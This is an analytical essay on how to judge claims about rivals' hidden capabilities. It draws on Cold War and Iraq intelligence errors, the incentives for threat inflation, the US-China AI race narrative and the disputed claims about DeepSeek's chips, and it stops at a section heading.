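Delayed releases are even harder to interpret, because a delay can mean that a laboratory is either ahead or behind. An outsider who suspected a stronger hidden model while Anthropic was still keeping Claude Mythos Preview to itself would have been right. But a failed training run also delays a release, and is likely to be followed by a second attempt, perhaps some departures, and a disappointing eventual model. If the laboratory lacks the chips to serve customers, its existing products should have usage limits, waiting lists or higher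 prices. A laboratory that delays a release for safety testing would tend to bring in outside testers and publish a report at the end. If the laboratory is instead using a much stronger model internally, its other work may speed up without an obvious reason. An observer who sees only the missed date can't tell which of these happened, and should change their estimate of the laboratory's capabilities very little.

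When a company buys chips without explanation, observers know about the chips but lack evidence of their purpose. A company stockpiling because it expects tighter export controls should buy heavily before the rule takes effect and much less afterwards, and some of the chips may sit in storage, drawing no power. A company that needs the chips to serve customers should show growing traffic. A reseller's chips should turn up elsewhere. A secret training run needs many chips working together, usually at one site or a few closely linked ones, and drawing heavy power for weeks without matching growth in public services. The more reliably outsiders could detect such a site, the more failing to find one counts as evidence against a secret run.

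Several weak signs can add up to a strong case, as Team B argued when it complained that the agencies judged each Soviet weapons program in isolation and missed the cumulative effect. But this holds only if the signs are independent. Suppose a laboratory publishes less, delays a model and buys unexplained chips, and each sign is one and a half times as likely with a secret program as without one. Independent signs would together raise the probability of a secret program from 20% to about 46%. But a company preparing a large commercial launch might do all three for that reason. If the second and third signs add nothing to the first, the probability rises only to 27%.

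## How past estimates of hidden weapons turned out

The best-known estimates of hidden weapons that could later be checked come from the Cold War and Iraq, where archives, defectors and inspectors eventually showed what had been there. Some estimates were too high and others too low.

| Case | Estimate at the time | What was really there | What corrected the estimate | What governments had done by then |
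|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet heavy bombers, 1955–57 | 500 to 800 by about 1960 | Fewer than 200, even in 1972 | Factory serial numbers and spy planes | Congress had added about $900 million for US air power |
| Soviet intercontinental missiles, 1957–61 | 140–200 launchers in mid-1961 | 4 | Satellites and a Soviet colonel | Washington had started or sped up about a dozen weapons programs |
| Iraqi weapons, 2002–03 | Chemical and biological stocks, a revived nuclear program | No stockpiles, no nuclear program | Searches after the invasion | A US-led coalition had invaded Iraq |
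| First Soviet atomic test | Most probably mid-1953 | August 29, 1949 | Radioactive dust in air filters | Washington had cut its forces and relied on its atomic monopoly |
| Soviet biological weapons, 1975–89 | Some illegal work | A program with tens of thousands of staff | Defectors | Washington had given up its own weapons under a treaty without inspections |
| Iraq's nuclear program before 1991 | A bomb in the late 1990s | A bomb perhaps one to three years away | Inspectors after the Gulf War | The coalition had gone to war with two nuclear sites on its target list |
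| Soviet intercontinental missiles, 1960s | "Some hundreds" of launchers by 1970 | More than 1,000 by the end of 1969 | Yearly satellite counts | Washington had capped its own force at 1,054 |

### The bomber gap

On July 13, 1955, American air attachés at Moscow's Aviation Day display counted 28 of the new jet bombers they called Bisons, in one group of ten and two of nine. Air Force analysts assumed that about half the fleet was in the air, so they doubled the count. According to CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the Soviets had apparently flown the same ten aircraft past the stand in different formations. Fred Kaplan treats that explanation as unconfirmed in his history of nuclear strategy, which is excerpted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

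The display mattered because it seemed to confirm an estimate that analysts were already reaching another way. They had worked out the floor space of the Bison factory from wartime German photographs. They then assumed two shifts of workers, steadily rising efficiency and a future second factory, which gave about 500 intercontinental bombers by the early 1960s. American targeting studies had also found that the Soviet Union would need about 500 bombers to destroy its supposed targets. The forecast therefore rested partly on analysts' assumptions about the war Moscow would plan. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) attributes the error to mirror-imaging: estimators assumed that the Soviet Union, which had little experience of long-range bombing, would build the kind of fleet the United States had. It cites a 1955 forecast of nearly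 800 heavy bombers by 1960.

In July 1956 the United States began flying the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, over the Soviet Union. In one popular account, the pilot Martin Knutson photographed 30 Bison bombers at an airfield near Leningrad, and analysts multiplied that number by the number of bomber bases, although those 30 were the entire fleet. According to the CIA's own history of the U-2, however, the July flights covered nine bomber bases and found no Bisons. Whichever account is right, a single airfield is a poor basis for estimating the size of a fleet, because a country can park all its bombers there or none.

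CIA economists found better evidence in the tail numbers of the Bison bombers. They saw numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory seemed to build Bisons in batches of five, while the Air Force forecast required batches of ten. The Air Force objected that the sample was too small, but the economists could work out how often they should have seen the missing numbers. If the factory had built in tens and the cameras had caught its aircraft at random, each sighting would have had an even chance of falling in the upper half of a batch, and the chance of all 15 sightings missing it would have been less than 1 in 30,000.

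The Soviet Union built only about a hundred Bisons, while the United States built almost 750 B-52s. By October 1972 the Soviet Union had 195 heavy bombers and tankers of all types, according to a declassified estimate on The Black Vault, a website that collects government documents.

### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik in October, the U.S. intelligence agencies dropped their large bomber forecasts. Kaplan found that Air Force analysts essentially replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number. In November, the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash program.

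That month, a panel of outside experts under H. Rowan Gaither gave President Eisenhower a report that relied on similar Air Force figures. Eisenhower had asked about shelters, but the Gaither report called for a broad military build-up and for raising defense spending by about half. Paul Nitze, later an adviser to Team B, wrote much of it. Eisenhower set most of it aside, but its conclusions leaked. He also had an aide find out what had happened to the bomber gap, and the answer made him doubt the new gap.

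By August 1958 the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests, though it forecast that the Soviet Union would soon deploy hundreds of the missiles. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the missile maker Convair, pointed out that a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it. He concluded that the CIA had missed some tests. The CIA found no sign of any others, and over the following months it slowly accepted that its forecast was wrong.

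The agencies' next forecast, released in February 1960, was lower but still far too high. A CIA study that Bird and Bird also reprint compares it with the number of launchers that analysts later established:

| Launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Agencies' forecast | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

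The US Army and Navy expected the Soviet Union to have only 50 missiles by mid-1961. Their estimate was much closer to the true number than the Air Force's, but a low estimate also served their budget interests, just as a high one served the Air Force's.

The agencies' main mistake was to assume that the Soviet Union would deploy the missile it kept testing, the SS-6, in large numbers. The SS-6 flew well, but it was huge, needed a lot of ground equipment, and could not stay fueled for long. Soviet leaders decided to deploy only a handful and wait for a smaller successor, while Premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass production.

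Even before satellites, there was evidence against a large Soviet missile force. CIA analysts calculated that building a force of 500 missiles might take up to 500,000 construction workers, and they saw no construction on that scale. The Air Force replied that U-2 spy planes had not covered the whole country. Some intelligence officers at the Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers, claimed that the missiles were hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

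In August 1960 the first fully successful Corona spy satellite brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the Americans and British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. In June 1961 U.S. intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 missile launchers. By September they had cut the figure to 10 to 25 in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published. They also forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, a range that includes the actual 91. The Air Force dissented even then and expected about 250.

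Secrecy alone can't explain the missile gap, because British analysts had much the same raw intelligence as the Americans and made better estimates of Soviet ICBMs. For most of the period, though, British estimates of shorter-range missiles were worse. American agencies had those about right, and the new evidence in 1961 supported their earlier figure of 250 to 300 medium-range launchers. Much of the difference between British and American estimates came from the assumptions analysts brought to the evidence.

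By the time the missile gap closed, the United States had about forty ICBMs to the Soviet Union's four, according to figures from former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*. The article argues that the rapid American buildup hastened an age in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. The buildup also had causes other than the forecasts. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) concedes that the forecasts contributed to the crisis but blames the effect of real Soviet successes in missiles and space. In March 1961, after his defense secretary had found no sign of a gap, President Kennedy still asked Congress for more missile submarines and more capacity to build missiles.

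### The build-up that forecasters underestimated

Over the next decade, American forecasts of Soviet missiles were too low. CIA's *NIE 11-8-64* (1964) projected "some hundreds" of ICBM launchers by the end of the decade. The Soviet Union passed 1,000 in 1969, and the estimate on The Black Vault gives 1,527 for October 1972. Satellites could by then photograph silos under construction, so analysts had a good idea of what would be ready in a year or two. But the photographs could not show when Soviet leaders planned to stop building. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* describes how analysts struggled for most of the 1960s to find criteria for judging the growth of the force.

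Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the University of Chicago, made these errors famous with a 1974 article in *Foreign Policy*. He compared the forecasts that US defense secretaries had given Congress since the early 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed. He made about fifty comparisons, covering ICBMs, submarine missiles and bombers, and in most of them even the high end of the forecast was too low. Wohlstetter concluded that the record did not fit the usual picture of an arms race, in which the United States exaggerates the threat and then overreacts to it.

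Critics replied that Wohlstetter had started counting just after the bomber and missile gaps, and that counts of launchers leave out quality. They added that Washington had put several warheads on each missile partly because it overestimated Soviet missile defenses. Wohlstetter could answer that one decade of low forecasts is enough to disprove a claim of *constant* exaggeration, which was his aim. But it doesn't show that forecasts usually run low. The fifty comparisons overlapped heavily, so a single mistake, the belief that the Soviet build-up would soon level off, could produce dozens of low forecasts.

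Some estimates were soon too high again. According to Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), some intelligence projections in the 1970s gave the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, but it had about 6,400.

### The first Soviet atomic bomb

In October 1946, the CIA's predecessor expected the Soviet Union to have an atomic bomb sometime between 1950 and 1953. The estimate became less accurate as analysts refined it. By July 1948, they considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible one. They repeated this forecast on August 24, 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb (Steury 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*).

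The analysts had based their estimate on how much uranium the Soviet Union could get. The United States and Britain controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, some of it more than half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2%. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had too little even of that. But a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium east every month. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except in making uranium metal, and 30 tons a month was enough to make about 60 tons of the metal each month.

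In a 1947 report, analysts acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two large reactors but dismissed the idea because they thought Soviet ore reserves could not support them. They had given an old survey more weight than current shipments. They also judged that spying on the American bomb project had helped the Soviets little, when it had saved them a year or two.

Although officials expected no Soviet test for years, they had prepared to detect one. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor", and by the spring of 1949 Air Force weather planes were routinely carrying filters to catch radioactive dust. On September 3 one of the planes collected some. Burr (2009), introducing declassified documents on the test, notes that this was the system's 112th alert and that natural events had caused the other 111. So many false alarms were tolerable only because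 each led to little more than some laboratory work, rather than to a rearmament program.

The first Soviet atomic test helped set off an arms race. It was among the reasons for NSC 68, a US government paper of April 1950 that called for massive military spending. By then the US Air Force had gone from underestimating the Soviet Union to overestimating it. In October 1949 it judged that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the northwestern United States, but according to Burr the Soviet Union had only a handful of usable bombs even at the end of 1951.

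### Weapons programs that resembled civilian work

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then greatly expanded its own program, partly through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made vaccines and medicines. American agencies suspected a violation, especially after anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found that believable. The scale of the program became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Satellites could photograph the institutes but not the fermenters inside, and a fermenter for anthrax looks much like one for vaccines.

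Iraq hid part of its nuclear program by enriching uranium with calutrons, which nobody was looking for. The United States had used these huge electromagnetic machines for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned them as inefficient, and Western analysts were watching mainly for centrifuges. Before the Gulf War of 1991, US agencies generally expected an Iraqi bomb in the late 1990s. International inspectors had been visiting Iraq for years, but only at the sites it declared, and they discovered the calutrons after the war. The Air Force's survey of the war found that planners had started with two nuclear targets and that inspectors later uncovered more than twenty sites.

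### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

The surprise of 1991 shaped the next estimate. In October 2002 US agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear program, and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, the coalition's search team, found no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program and destroyed its chemical stocks in 1991. Iraq did have missiles that flew somewhat farther than UN rules allowed.

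Some of the evidence behind US intelligence agencies' prewar claims about Iraqi weapons was weak. Much of what they said about mobile biological laboratories came from an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Most of the agencies also thought that Iraq wanted some aluminum tubes for centrifuges, but experts at the Department of Energy correctly thought they were for artillery rockets. The underlying problem was the assumption, reasonable after 1991, that gaps in the evidence probably meant Saddam Hussein was hiding weapons, as he had before. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments. But the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the conclusion that Iraq had such weapons had been plausible on the evidence, though analysts had stated it with far too much certainty.

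In Iraq, better observation came before the 2003 invasion but did not prevent it. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and carried out hundreds of inspections. On March 7, 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear program. American officials took the empty sites as evidence of Iraqi deception, and the invasion began less than two weeks later.

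### What analysts overestimated and what they missed

In the bomber and missile gaps, analysts overestimated how many copies of a known weapon a rival would build. They had seen a real prototype, worked out how many the factories could produce, and assumed that Soviet leaders wanted as many as possible. In 1949 and before 1991, they underestimated how soon a rival could make something for the first time, especially with a method that American engineers had not used or had abandoned. In the case of the Soviet biological program, they misjudged the purpose of buildings they could see.

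The Soviet missile build-up of the 1960s doesn't fit this division, because analysts underestimated the number of missiles even though they were large and visible. The analysts were also forecasting decisions that Soviet leaders may not yet have made. Satellites can't photograph decisions, and a state can surprise its rivals this way without hiding anything.

Mirror-imaging led analysts to both overestimate and underestimate rivals. They expected a Soviet bomber fleet like the American one, and they discounted poor ore and obsolete machines that American engineers would not have chosen. Raising every estimate would not have fixed the problem, because it would have made the bomber forecast worse, and a higher estimate of Iraq's centrifuges would not have led anyone to the calutrons.

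New ways of observing helped most when the weapon was large and had to be kept outdoors. After four years of argument, Corona satellite photographs settled the number of Soviet ICBMs in about a year. For work inside ordinary buildings, the decisive evidence came from defectors or from inspectors who could go in. In an AI program, large data centers are closer to the missiles, while training methods are closer to calutrons, the uranium-enrichment machines that could be hidden indoors.

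### How much a few famous cases can prove

Three of the seven cases in the first table are overestimates and four are underestimates. If they were a random sample of all mistaken estimates, the 95% confidence interval for the share that were too high would run from about 10% to 82%, which gives almost no information about the true share. The split also depends on which cases are included. Adding the wartime fear of a German atomic bomb would make it four to four.

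The cases are also not independent. The missile gap estimate was based on the number from the bomber gap, and the 2002 error was partly a reaction to the 1991 error. The missile gap may likewise have made analysts slow to forecast a large Soviet force in the 1960s.

The list includes almost no successful estimates, because historians write far more about intelligence failures than about estimates that were roughly right, such as the count of medium-range missiles in 1961. It also leaves out programs that were never discovered. These cases therefore can't show how often a warning about a rival's hidden weapons is correct. To measure that, someone would have to score every estimate an agency issued on a subject, including the dull ones, against what later came to light. Wohlstetter's study came closest, but it covered only one country's largest weapons for about ten years.

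## Who gains from overstating a rival's strength

A speaker can inflate a threat without lying, by describing a real possibility accurately and leaving out how unlikely it is. The military services whose missile-gap estimates suited their budgets could have done this. *Alarums and Excursions*, a chapter from the Cato Institute, compares the method to warning a beginner on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope about avalanches by telling stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. Cato is a libertarian research institute that favors less US military action abroad, so it has its own reasons to find threats exaggerated.

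### Who pays when a warning is wrong

Few people can check a claim about a foreign weapon. Governments own most of the satellites and employ the spies, and a voter has little reason to spend weeks studying the subject when one vote will change nothing. The Cato chapter, which draws on the economist Mancur Olson, argues that policy then tends to follow the interests of whoever has the most at stake. A weapons program brings large gains to a few companies and towns and costs each taxpayer a little, so its supporters organize and the taxpayers don't. By the same reasoning, the government will do too little about a threat if the response would hurt one industry badly and help everyone else slightly.

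The way losses are shared can greatly change a speaker's incentive to warn of a threat. If a missed threat does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, preparing is worthwhile when the probability of the threat exceeds 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Suppose an official bears only a tenth of the loss from a false alarm, because taxpayers bear the rest, but takes the full blame for a miss. That official's threshold is 0.1 / 9.1, or about 1%. A contractor who would build the defense makes money even from a false alarm, and so gains from a warning at any probability. An exporter has the opposite bias. If it would lose 1 in sales from a false alarm but only 0.1 from a missed threat, because others bear most of the harm, it gains from an alarm only when the probability is above about 91%.

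Officials do get blamed for false alarms, though. The psychologists Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe how critics attacked US agencies for failing to connect the clues before September 11, and then for connecting too many in the case of Iraq. An agency that responds by raising or lowering its threshold for a warning only trades false alarms for missed threats, or the reverse. Tetlock and Mellers add that agencies under this pressure may obscure their track records, because clear forecasts are easier to criticize. A warning that a rival could soon take the lead is very hard to prove wrong if it gives no date or probability.

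That vagueness is one reason overstatements are corrected late. Another, according to Cato, is that organizations created in response to a threat outlast it, and may talk about it more when its disappearance endangers their funding.

### Why debate did not correct the claims about Iraq

In a democracy, the press, independent experts and the opposition are supposed to expose exaggerated threats. Political scientists call this the marketplace of ideas. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, asked why this process had failed before the invasion of Iraq. He counted a claim as threat inflation if it went beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible, or if it rested on a double standard for evidence or on circular reasoning, as when officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostility to prove he had weapons and the weapons to prove his hostility. He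 also counted a series of worst-case claims about unrelated facts, because honest errors should sometimes understate the threat.

Until 2002, Washington had mostly debated whether it could keep Iraq from attacking its neighbors, and most experts thought it could. Kaufmann argued that the Bush administration won by changing the question to whether Saddam might attack Americans directly. Most voters had no settled views on that, and few politicians wanted to look soft. The White House also controlled the intelligence, and in October 2002 it released part of the official estimate but withheld forty caveats and dissents until July 2003. None of the more than 130 members of Congress who attended hearings in the summer and fall of 2002 questioned the administration's claims about Saddam's intentions or the supposed nuclear threat. In a count of 393 sources on network television news early in 2003,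 4% were Americans expressing skepticism about the policy.

A year after the invasion, with no stockpiles found, 57% of Americans still believed that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction.

Kaufmann wrote that the errors did not come from the intelligence agencies. That now looks too generous to the agencies, since the presidential commission of 2005 found them wrong in almost all their prewar judgments. Some of the officials who exaggerated probably believed the claims they passed on but left out the doubts.

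Other scholars disputed his explanation. In *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann, 2005), Ronald Krebs argued that September 11, not presidential power, was the decisive cause. In his view, the attacks led Americans to think about what was possible instead of what was probable, and Democrats could find no argument against the Iraq War that voters would accept. The Duck of Minerva's *Was effective opposition to the Iraq War impossible?* (2005) found this largely persuasive but potentially circular, because the opposition's failure does not prove that a better-organized one would have failed too. *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) rejected both presidential power and public fear as explanations, and noted that the opposition had already fallen silent early in 2002.

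The disagreement affects what to expect with AI. Most of Kaufmann's causes are permanent features of American government, so similar failures could recur at any time, although he warned that one case can't show how often. On Krebs's account, such failures require a shock first, and competition with China has produced nothing comparable to September 11. The government also has less control over the evidence than it did with Iraq. Anyone with enough hardware can test an open-weight model, so a false claim about a released Chinese model may last only a few weeks. A claim about undeclared chips or a secret model is much closer to the Iraqi case.

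### Developers and the race with China

American developers gain when China looks strong and they want something from Washington. In March 2025, responding to a White House request for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google described a global competition that policy would decide. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes both and calls the reasoning behind such appeals the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that the country should win first and deal with the risks later. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), OpenAI has also argued that limits on the use of copyrighted material would hurt America's chances against China.

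The same argument supports requests for public money. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Private developers employ most of the people who could carry out such a program.

A developer would rather seem far ahead to customers and investors, however, and accusing a Chinese rival of distillation supports that impression. Developers therefore don't always gain from making China look strong, and it helps to know whom a company was addressing when it described a rival.

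Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, made the best-known scholarly critique of the AI race narrative in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that the race for global dominance began as a fiction. He writes that stronger versions of the narrative circulate almost only in the West, and that many of the people who promote them profit through investments or looser rules. The actual race to AGI is mainly among US companies.

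The evidence about who gains from overstating a rival's strength is stronger than the evidence about China's intentions. Chinese leaders may talk about AI differently and still compete hard, and a government racing in secret would have good reason not to say so. China's public 2017 national AI plan aimed to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, so OpenAI's warning had some basis.

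Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and several colleagues, traces the argument through newspaper advertisements, industry white papers and congressional hearings. It cites an essay against AI safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Documents like these show that companies used the argument, but it is harder to show that it changed any law, because many politicians were already worried about China.

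Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate subcommittee hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach found three themes that industry witnesses often raised and senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies are building it in line with American values. Under the last theme, which Leach calls AI nationalism, Rijul Gupta of DeepMedia AI cautioned senators against copying China's regulations, and Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party.

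The study shows how senators adopted the industry's language, but not how common the China argument was, because Leach does not count how often witnesses used it. Some of the passages classed as AI nationalism don't mention China. One is a request from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that new laws spare small companies and open-source research. Industry's share of the witnesses is also uncertain. Leach gives it as ten of sixteen, which doesn't match the total of 21 witnesses, so it could be anywhere from just under half to nearly two-thirds.

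*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing, puts more of the responsibility on governments. It finds that officials and policy commentators drive the Cold War comparison because they see AI as central to national security, while critics say the comparison exaggerates China's abilities and serves commercial interests. Companies may have found an audience that was already receptive.

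### The Build American AI campaign

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Its backers include Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (October 2025) reported that the committee had created an offshoot, Build American AI, to run ads for federal rather than state regulation.

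The following May, Wired reported that Build American AI was behind a campaign that paid social media influencers to promote American AI and present Chinese AI as a threat. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which summarizes Wired's findings, lists the dangers to jobs, data privacy and national security that the influencers were encouraged to discuss. These are everyday worries that have little to do with the dispute between state and federal regulators that the group was founded to influence. Kaufmann described the same tactic in the Iraq debate, where advocates who were losing on one question introduced another on which they could win.

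Campaign filings disclose some of the money involved. According to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), Leading the Future raised $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders, and had about $51 million on hand. It gave affiliates $13 million: $5 million each to American Mission and Think Big, and $3 million to a committee in Florida. Before the March primary, American Mission ran an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress in Texas. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the advertisement didn't mention AI but praised Gober's support for technology investment to "defeat China".

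None of that $13 million went to Build American AI, so these transfers don't show who paid the influencers. Unlike a super PAC, a nonprofit of this kind generally doesn't have to name its donors. Although the link between the two groups is well documented, there is no similar documentation of how the money moved. The payment doesn't make the influencers' claims false. It is mainly a reason for viewers to count a hundred similar videos as roughly one opinion.

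### Contractors, chip makers and agencies

The Cato chapter argues that defense contractors' warnings of danger are unconvincing because the contractors so obviously stand to gain, so they mostly fund analysts, lobby, and spread their factories across many congressional districts. One exception was Thomas Lanphier of Convair, who insisted that the CIA had missed Soviet missile tests. In AI, there is little distinction between contractors and developers. Palantir sells software to the US military, and so did Scale AI under Alexandr Wang, who made the best-known claim about DeepSeek's hidden chips.

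Chip makers that want to sell to China benefit when officials in Washington think the danger is small or that few restricted chips leak through, because officials who see more leakage are likely to tighten the controls. But a chip maker can also gain by describing China as strong. If Chinese companies can soon make good chips themselves, controls only make American firms lose customers. In the hearings that Leach studied, William Dally of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, said that the "AI genie" was already out of the bottle because anyone could send software anywhere. He also asked senators to weigh security concerns against preserving the American lead. Both points are reasonable, but they also favor Nvidia, which would lose sales under stricter rules.

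Government agencies tend to promote threats that suit the work they already do and neglect threats that would force them to reorganize, according to Cato. A cyber command would therefore emphasize Chinese hacking models and might pay less attention to an AI danger that called for inspectors or economists. The theory fits some agencies poorly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation helped show that Kimi K3 was far behind American models at cyberattacks, a result unlikely to frighten Congress. A low score does suit an administration that wants its export controls to look effective, though.

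### Safety campaigners and Chinese state media

People who campaign for slower AI development have mixed incentives. Their case depends on AI being dangerous, which gives them a reason to believe high estimates of what hidden models can do. But a strong Chinese rival is the most common argument against slowing down, so they also have a reason to believe that China is behind or isn't racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites an essay whose title blames "China hawks" for manufacturing the race. By contrast, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote a detailed scenario in which the United States and China race to AGI. They meant it as a prediction rather than a recommendation, but a reader who accepts it may conclude that America should hurry.

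Chinese companies want to look strong to customers and investors but harmless to the officials in Washington who could restrict them. A company that has obtained restricted chips would rather credit its success to clever methods. Boasting can help a rival's alarmists, as it did when Khrushchev claimed to be mass-producing missiles.

Chinese state media have an interest in making every American warning look invented. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026), published by the Communist Party's main newspaper, for example, accuses Washington of exaggerating threats. It retells Wired's story at length, then adds the annual US intelligence assessment, which it calls hysterical, a congressional hearing, and a government test of DeepSeek's models. It presents all of them as parts of one chain, which overstates how coordinated the American warnings are, since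 the only connection it offers is that influencers and officials use similar language. It also says that the network had raised "hundreds of millions of dollars", when the total announced in April was a little over $140 million.

About two weeks later, OpenAI reported that users in China had used its models for apparent covert campaigns to influence American debates about AI. Rosen (2026) treats this as proof that Beijing had interfered in local disputes over data centers. OpenAI can see user activity that outsiders can't, so it may well be right about the accounts. But OpenAI needs data centers, and a report of Chinese meddling makes local opponents of these projects look worse. The accounts' participation in the debate also isn't evidence that they changed anyone's mind.

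### Judging a claim from an interested speaker

Someone who gains from a claim may still be right, or at least closer to the truth than others, as the Army and Navy were about Soviet missiles. People with a stake in a subject also often know the most about it. A chip maker knows where it shipped its products, and a developer can see who is querying its models. Dismissing what they say would lose some of the best evidence, so it makes more sense to examine the claim itself.

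A claim about a rival's strength is easier to judge if it is specific. "China is catching up" fits almost any future, whereas a claim that a named laboratory has 100,000 chips of a certain type could turn out to be wrong. Whoever makes the claim should also be able to say what evidence would count against it. Outsiders can test a released model within days, but to check a claim about undeclared chips they would need shipping records, power data or a witness. There may be no way to test a claim that a government is secretly determined to win.

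It also matters whether the speaker has published the evidence, including the parts that don't fit the claim. The public version of the 2002 Iraq estimate contained plenty of evidence but left out forty caveats that readers needed. An agency that has to protect a source can show the material to outsiders with security clearances, provided it doesn't choose them for their opinions, which is how the government chose Team B.

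Finally, a claim deserves more weight when it runs against the speaker's interest. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that large numbers of restricted chips are leaking into China, and a company that wants tighter controls says that they are. If the company would say so 90% of the time when the leak was large and 80% of the time when it wasn't, its statement raises the probability only to about 33%. If a chip exporter instead admits to a large leak, and would do so 30% of the time when the leak was real and 3% of the time when it wasn't, the probability rises to about 81%. But a speaker's interest can be hard to identify. An exporter might admit to leaks to argue that controls don't work and Washington should drop them, and then the admission would be much weaker evidence.

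## DeepSeek R1 and the claims of hidden Chinese chips

The best-known claim about a rival's undeclared chips concerns DeepSeek, an AI company that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund called High-Flyer. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, along with a detailed account of the training. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, a version of V3 with extra training in step-by-step reasoning. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on benchmarks and cost users about one-thirtieth as much. Both models were open-weight, so outsiders could confirm that they worked.

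They could not confirm how DeepSeek had built them. The company said that it had trained V3 on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip weakened to comply with US export rules, and that the final training run had cost about $5.6 million. On Monday, January 27, American technology stocks had one of their biggest one-day falls in recent memory, according to *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* (McKenna, 2025). Nvidia alone lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Investors had expected AI to need ever more chips, and R1 was a sign that it might need far fewer.

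### Wang's claim

Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, had offered a different explanation the week before. He told CNBC that his company's tests showed R1 was about as good as the best American models. "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s", he said, adding that DeepSeek couldn't talk about them because of US export controls. The H100 had been Nvidia's leading AI chip until Blackwell arrived in late 2024, and US rules barred its sale to China.

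Wang had tests to support what he said about the model, but he cited only his "understanding" for his claim about the chips. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with DeepSeek, replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview. Ted Mortonson, a technology strategist at the investment firm Baird, also doubted that H800s would have been enough and said he didn't put much trust in what Chinese companies say. None of the three cited a shipping record, an invoice or a witness in the remarks McKenna collected.

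The doubters mostly inferred from R1's quality that DeepSeek must have used better chips than it admitted to. That follows only if DeepSeek's methods were no more efficient than American ones, an assumption much like the mirror-imaging behind the bomber gap. DeepSeek's silence about H100s didn't help settle the matter, because a company without any would also have had no reason to mention them.

### What the cost figures counted

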